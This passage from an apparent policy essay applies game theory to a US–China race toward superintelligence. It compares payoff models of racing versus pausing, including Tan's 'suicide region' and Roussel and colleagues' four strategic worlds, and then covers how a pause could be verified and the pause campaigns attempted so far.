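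In this comparison, winning is worth 1, defeat 0 and losing control −C. If both states pause, they make the technology safe first and then have an equal chance of winning, which is worth 0.5 to each. If one races while the other pauses, the racer is sure to finish first but loses control with probability *p*, so racing is worth (1 − *p*) − *p*C. This is more than 0.5 only if C is below (0.5 − *p*)/*p*. That limit is 9 when *p* is 5 percent, about 2.3 when it is 15 percent, and 0 when it is 50 percent. At 50 percent, a state gains nothing by racing against a pausing rival, even if it thinks losing control would be no worse than defeat.

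If both states race, each is equally likely to win and gets 0.5(1 − *p*) − *p*C. A state that pauses while its rival races gets −*p*C, because it cannot win but still suffers if its rival loses control. A state whose rival is racing therefore gains 0.5(1 − *p*) by racing too, however large C is. The table shows what one state gets if *p* is 15 percent.

| This state | Its rival | Payoff if C is 1 | Payoff if C is 4 |
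|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| Pauses | Races | −0.15 | −0.60 |

If C is 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 0.28 instead of 0.50. If C is 4, they are in a trust dilemma, because racing against a pausing rival is worse than pausing too. A higher *p* or C can therefore remove a state's reason to race when its rival pauses, but not when its rival races.

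In a trust dilemma, a state still needs some confidence that its rival will pause. If C is 4, it should pause only if it thinks the chance of that is at least 63 percent. If C is 10, a 27 percent chance is enough. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that the more dangerous a race is, the less confidence each side needs in the other.

The case leaves out a lot, including war, other countries and what a victory would do to the winner's own citizens. Its most important simplification may be the assumption that a pause removes the risk completely. If a pause only reduced the risk from 15 percent to 10 percent, racing against a pausing rival would be the better choice whenever C is below 8, instead of below 2.3. People who think more time would do little for safety therefore have less reason to pause, even if they think the risk is high.

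### Why a bigger catastrophe may not slow a race

David Tan, who works on finance at Macquarie University, studies a state that has to decide whether to launch a dangerous system now or let its rival launch first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the two sides these payoffs:

- The state that launches first gets (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- The state that follows gets SπV − (1 − π)D.

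Tan finds that launching first is better than following whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), where V is the value of the prize, I is the cost of the investment, S is the follower's share of the prize, and π is the chance that the system is safe. The formula leaves out D, the loss each side would suffer in a catastrophe, because both sides face the same expected loss, (1 − π)D, which cancels out when a state compares launching with following.

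Suppose the system has an 85 percent chance of being safe, the investment costs 10, each side would lose 400 in a catastrophe, and the follower gets no share of the prize. A state then prefers to launch first if the prize is worth more than about 12, but it expects a net gain only if the prize is worth more than about 82. Between these values, it launches even though it expects a net loss. If the prize is worth 50, for example, launching gives it −27.5 on average, compared with −60 for following.

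Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe is 800 instead of 400, the upper limit rises from 82 to 153 and the lower limit doesn't change. So a worse catastrophe gives states more opportunities to launch when they shouldn't.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state can keep the peace by not attacking, so a more destructive war makes it less willing to strike first. In Tan's race, a state that holds back still faces the same risk of catastrophe because its rival launches its AI anyway.

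This is also why Tan disagrees with a 2025 RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon. They found that states could stably cooperate if the harm from misaligned AI would exceed what the first mover stood to gain. Tan thinks their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his describes a race already under way. The worked case contains both results, since C affects a state's choice if its rival pauses but cancels out if the rival races.

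The cancellation assumes that a state can't make its rival's system any safer by holding back. That may be wrong, because a rival with nobody close behind might take more care. Suppose, in the worked case, that a state racing alone has a 15 percent chance of losing control, but that competition raises this to 25 percent. Pausing while the rival races then gives −0.15C, and joining the race gives 0.375 − 0.25C, so staying out is better if C is above 3.75. If competition makes everyone much less careful, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman expect, the size of the catastrophe can therefore be a reason to stop.

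Tan suggests two ways to change the payoffs. In one, a regulator would require anyone launching a system to deposit a large sum first, and would keep the money if independent experts had not certified the system as safe. To cover the harm to both sides, the deposit would have to be twice D, the harm to each side. Tan admits that nobody could pay this if D meant the end of the world, but he thinks a smaller deposit would still help.

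Alternatively, the winner could promise the loser a share of the prize. With the numbers above, promising about 46 percent would be enough to stop states from launching too early. But the loser would have to believe that a state with overwhelming power would keep its promise. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China has the same weakness.

### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. But the paper includes its formulas, so readers can try other numbers.

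A state can race, with a 15 percent chance of losing control if it wins, or pause to make its system completely safe. What it should do depends on four variables:

- how far one state is ahead of the other
- how much more the winner gets than the loser
- how bad a loss of control would be, compared with the benefit of a safe win
- how uncertain the technology is.

The worked case is a special version of this model in which the states are equal, the loser gets nothing and a state that races always beats one that pauses. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing improves a state's chances but doesn't guarantee victory. A state that pauses may therefore still win, and if a loss of control is bad enough, it should pause even if its rival races.

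The variables determine which of four "worlds" the states are in. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, each should do what it expects the other to do. In Safe Harmony, each pauses whatever the other does. The table applies the formulas to two equal states and shows which values of C lead to each of these worlds.

| | Racing gives an 82% chance of beating a paused rival, loser gets nothing | Racing gives a 68% chance, loser gets nothing | Racing gives an 82% chance, loser gets 30% of the prize |
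|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Below 1.6 | Below 0.8 | Below 0.8 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 0.8 to 5.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 2.2 | Above 5.9 |

States have more reason to pause if racing improves their chances of winning only a little, or if the loser still does fairly well. A government could therefore weaken its rival's reasons to race by promising to share the benefits of superintelligence, if the rival believed the promise.

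The fourth world, Subversion, requires one state to be far ahead. Suppose the leader would have a 95 percent chance of winning if both states raced or both paused. The other state can raise its chance from 5 percent to 18 percent by racing while the leader pauses, and it does better by racing if C is below about 3.9. The leader still prefers to pause, because it has an 82 percent chance of winning safely. A large lead can make the leader careful, as Aschenbrenner hopes, but the weaker state may then race and expose everybody to the risk.

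Some of the model's assumptions favour a moratorium. One is that a state that pauses runs no risk of losing control, however long the technical problems would take to solve. Roussel and colleagues also describe their fourth variable as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas somebody always builds it, so the variable only affects how sure the stronger side is of winning.

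The 15 percent figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, whose estimates of the risk of catastrophe varied widely. If the risk were 5 percent, Preemption between equal states would extend to much higher values of C.

They would also like to add a third option, in which a state carries on but takes more care, and they expect it to be the best choice under some narrow conditions. Amodei now recommends something close to this.

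### The best replies of those who would race

A state that thinks superintelligence is dangerous may still race because its rival thinks it is less dangerous. Suppose both states set C at 4, but one thinks the chance of losing control is 15 percent and the other thinks it is 5 percent. The first would pause if it expected the second to pause. But the second would race whatever the first did, because at 5 percent racing is the better choice unless C is above 9. The first state can work this out, so it races too, although it thinks both of them are making a mistake.

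Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are well informed. But a government could easily believe that superintelligence would bring military dominance without believing that anyone would lose control of it. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction unless they see concrete evidence, and so to underestimate the danger of losing control. So convincing evidence of that danger would be worth sharing with a rival, even during a race.

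A state has more reason to race if its rival is less careful. In the worked case with C at 4, joining a race improves a state's payoff by 0.425. If the rival has a 30 percent chance of losing control instead of 15, joining improves the payoff by 0.725, because the rival is more likely to cause an accident that the state could prevent by winning. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. The people who fear a catastrophe most may therefore race hardest if they trust themselves more than their competitors.

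Tan notes that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have all justified building advanced AI in roughly this way. But two rivals who each think the other is more dangerous cannot both be right. The argument also leaves out the risk that one state's haste will make the other less careful.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that states could make a careless rival safer, without having to beat it, by sharing alignment methods. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States acted on the same reasoning during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authority. Sharing would be harder if an alignment method also made AI more capable, since the rival might use it to go faster.

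Some governments might think defeat would be as bad as extinction. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control. If it stops, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence. It regards Chinese dominance and a loss of control as equally bad. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead.

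Rendall and colleagues quote a passage from *Superintelligence Strategy* that compares this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when scientists were considering whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. The disagreement is about how large C should be, which game theory can't settle. Citizens might choose a much higher C than their leaders, who would lose power in a defeat.

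These replies justify racing against a rival that is already racing or soon will be, but they give a state much less reason to start a race, because starting one could create the rival it fears. This distinction matters a great deal for the United States because the public evidence does not show that China's leaders are racing to superintelligence in the way Aschenbrenner fears.

### Racing compared with other policies

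The worked example leaves out war. Rendall and colleagues think a race could increase the chance of a war over Taiwan, where companies make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Smaller countries could ally with a superpower and hope to share in its victory. This would work only if their ally built superintelligence first, kept control of it and avoided a devastating war. The ally would also have to respect their independence afterwards, when they could no longer force it to.

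Barnett and Scher rate four policies by how dangerous they are. The first is for governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop AI development everywhere, and later use it. The other three are for America to race through a national project, for governments to leave companies mostly alone, and for states to hold one another back by threatening sabotage. They use "bad lock-in" to mean a permanent bad outcome, such as a worldwide dictatorship.

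| Policy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher favour a halt, and their ratings are judgements about one that works. They admit that a halt would be difficult to put in place, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. A halt that failed could be much more dangerous than the table suggests, because careful states would have stopped while a less careful one carried on.

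They also argue, more modestly, that even people who don't want a halt now should want humanity to be able to stop AI development together if it ever decides to. A government could support an Off Switch for this reason without first deciding how large *p* or C is. But governments would have to build the Off Switch before they needed it, and building it would require much of the monitoring that a halt requires.

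### Could anyone check that a rival had stopped?

Imperfect monitoring can be enough to deter cheating. In the worked case with C at 1, a state gets 0.50 by honouring an agreement to pause. If it cheats, it gets 0.70 if its rival doesn't notice and 0.28 if its rival notices in time to race as an equal. Cheating is worse than honouring the agreement once the chance of being caught in time is above about 47 percent. If C is 4, a state would do worse by cheating even if nobody noticed, so monitoring only has to reassure each side that the other sees the danger too.

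However, the monitoring has to be quick. If a rival noticed the cheating only after the cheat had a large lead, the rival could no longer race as an equal, and its threat to do so would deter nobody.

Inspections can also endanger the country that allows them, because inspectors who see enough to know that it is keeping its promise may also learn enough to threaten its security. Katzke and Futerman rely here on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this is the main reason arms control is so rare.

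Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that an agreement works best if inspectors can easily tell military technology from civilian, and if the technology is not already used throughout the army and the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would do better, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody yet depends on superintelligence for anything. A country could also run its military AI in separate buildings that inspectors would not have to enter.

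They suggest combining several kinds of monitoring:

- Satellites and other intelligence tools could find large data centres, which take a long time to build and use a great deal of electricity.
- Chips could have built-in features that limit or report how their owners use them.
- Outside auditors could examine what companies are doing with their computers.
- Employees could report violations that machines and inspectors missed.

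Monitoring chips and electricity use would probably expose a country that tried to build a huge new data centre in secret. It would be less reliable at showing what known data centres were being used for. An automated AI researcher can run on the same chips that answer customers' questions, so an inspector might notice nothing unusual. Katzke and Futerman wrote in 2024, before AI companies had automated much of their research, and it has since become harder to tell a superintelligence project from an ordinary AI business.

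Monitoring would also become less effective over time. Katzke and Futerman concede that it would be harder if developers could spread training across many small sites or needed far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

Suppose a project needs 100,000 chips today, and algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year, close to Tadepalli's estimate of recent progress. After five years, the same project would need only about 1,000 chips. A halt would slow this progress if it covered research as well as large training runs, but a few researchers with a new idea are much harder to detect than a data centre.

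A treaty would therefore have to cover more than buildings. Barnett and Scher consider controls on specialised chips, monitoring of the computers that governments know about, and protection for finished models and the methods for making them. They also want emergency plans, so that governments know how to respond to a dangerous system before they have worked out the cause.

They expect that a halt might have to last decades. Their report contains about 400 research questions on the four policies, including how much computing governments would have to monitor and what else they could control. A working treaty would need answers to many of these, though governments might agree on a short pause without them.

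People also disagree about how to enforce such a treaty. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think this would rarely be necessary, because a government that understood the danger would have no reason to break the agreement while others were keeping it. Their argument is convincing if governments are in a trust dilemma, but a government that thought the risk was small would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, so other countries would need some way to make it comply.

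Some writers propose an international agency to regulate superintelligence, or a single international project with a monopoly on advanced research. The monopoly is modeled on the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control. Rendall and colleagues think such proposals face some of the obstacles that have long blocked international control of atomic energy. They consider joint safety research more achievable, and suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international discussions as a first step.

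Good monitoring could even make the end of a race more dangerous. Tan argues that while neither side is close to superintelligence, reliable information lets both slow down because each can see that the other isn't about to win. But a state that learned its rival was nearly finished might rush out an unsafe system. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, too, teams that know they are close cut safety the most. States would therefore do better to stop well before anyone was close, and to agree beforehand on what the loser would get.

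### What people have tried so far

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed its open letter, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but their companies carried on building more powerful systems.

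In October 2025, the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. In a poll by the institute, 64 percent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

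Critics mostly said a ban would not work. As Roussel and colleagues report, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed to Alibaba's plans for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion, and warned that stopping would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a good objection to America stopping alone, which is also its worst choice in the worked case if China races. The objection is much weaker if both countries agree to stop and each can check that the other has done so.

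Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see losing control as more harmful, so a moratorium may be closer to their interests than most people assume. They point out that President Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and that 28 countries signed a declaration on catastrophic AI risks at Bletchley Park the next month. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

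But most of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and in America the trend has since partly reversed. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues add that when his administration cut recently hired staff, it dismissed most of the federal employees working on AI, including those working on safety. Public concern may have kept growing, but governments have not reliably acted on it.

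Companies have made the clearest sacrifices. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped using the research model responsible and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic paused some of its training. Both were mainly responding to faults in their own systems, which a company has good reason to fix even during a race. These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a while, but they are weak evidence that rivals would stop if the others did.

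Many people have hoped that a serious but survivable accident would persuade states to cooperate. Tan doubts it, because an accident that makes a catastrophe look worse raises D, which cancels out once a race has begun. If the accident also makes each side think the other is more careless, it could even make them race faster. The Hugging Face attack did little damage, so it is only a weak test of his prediction. It helped persuade Amodei, but not Trump, that the whole industry should slow down.
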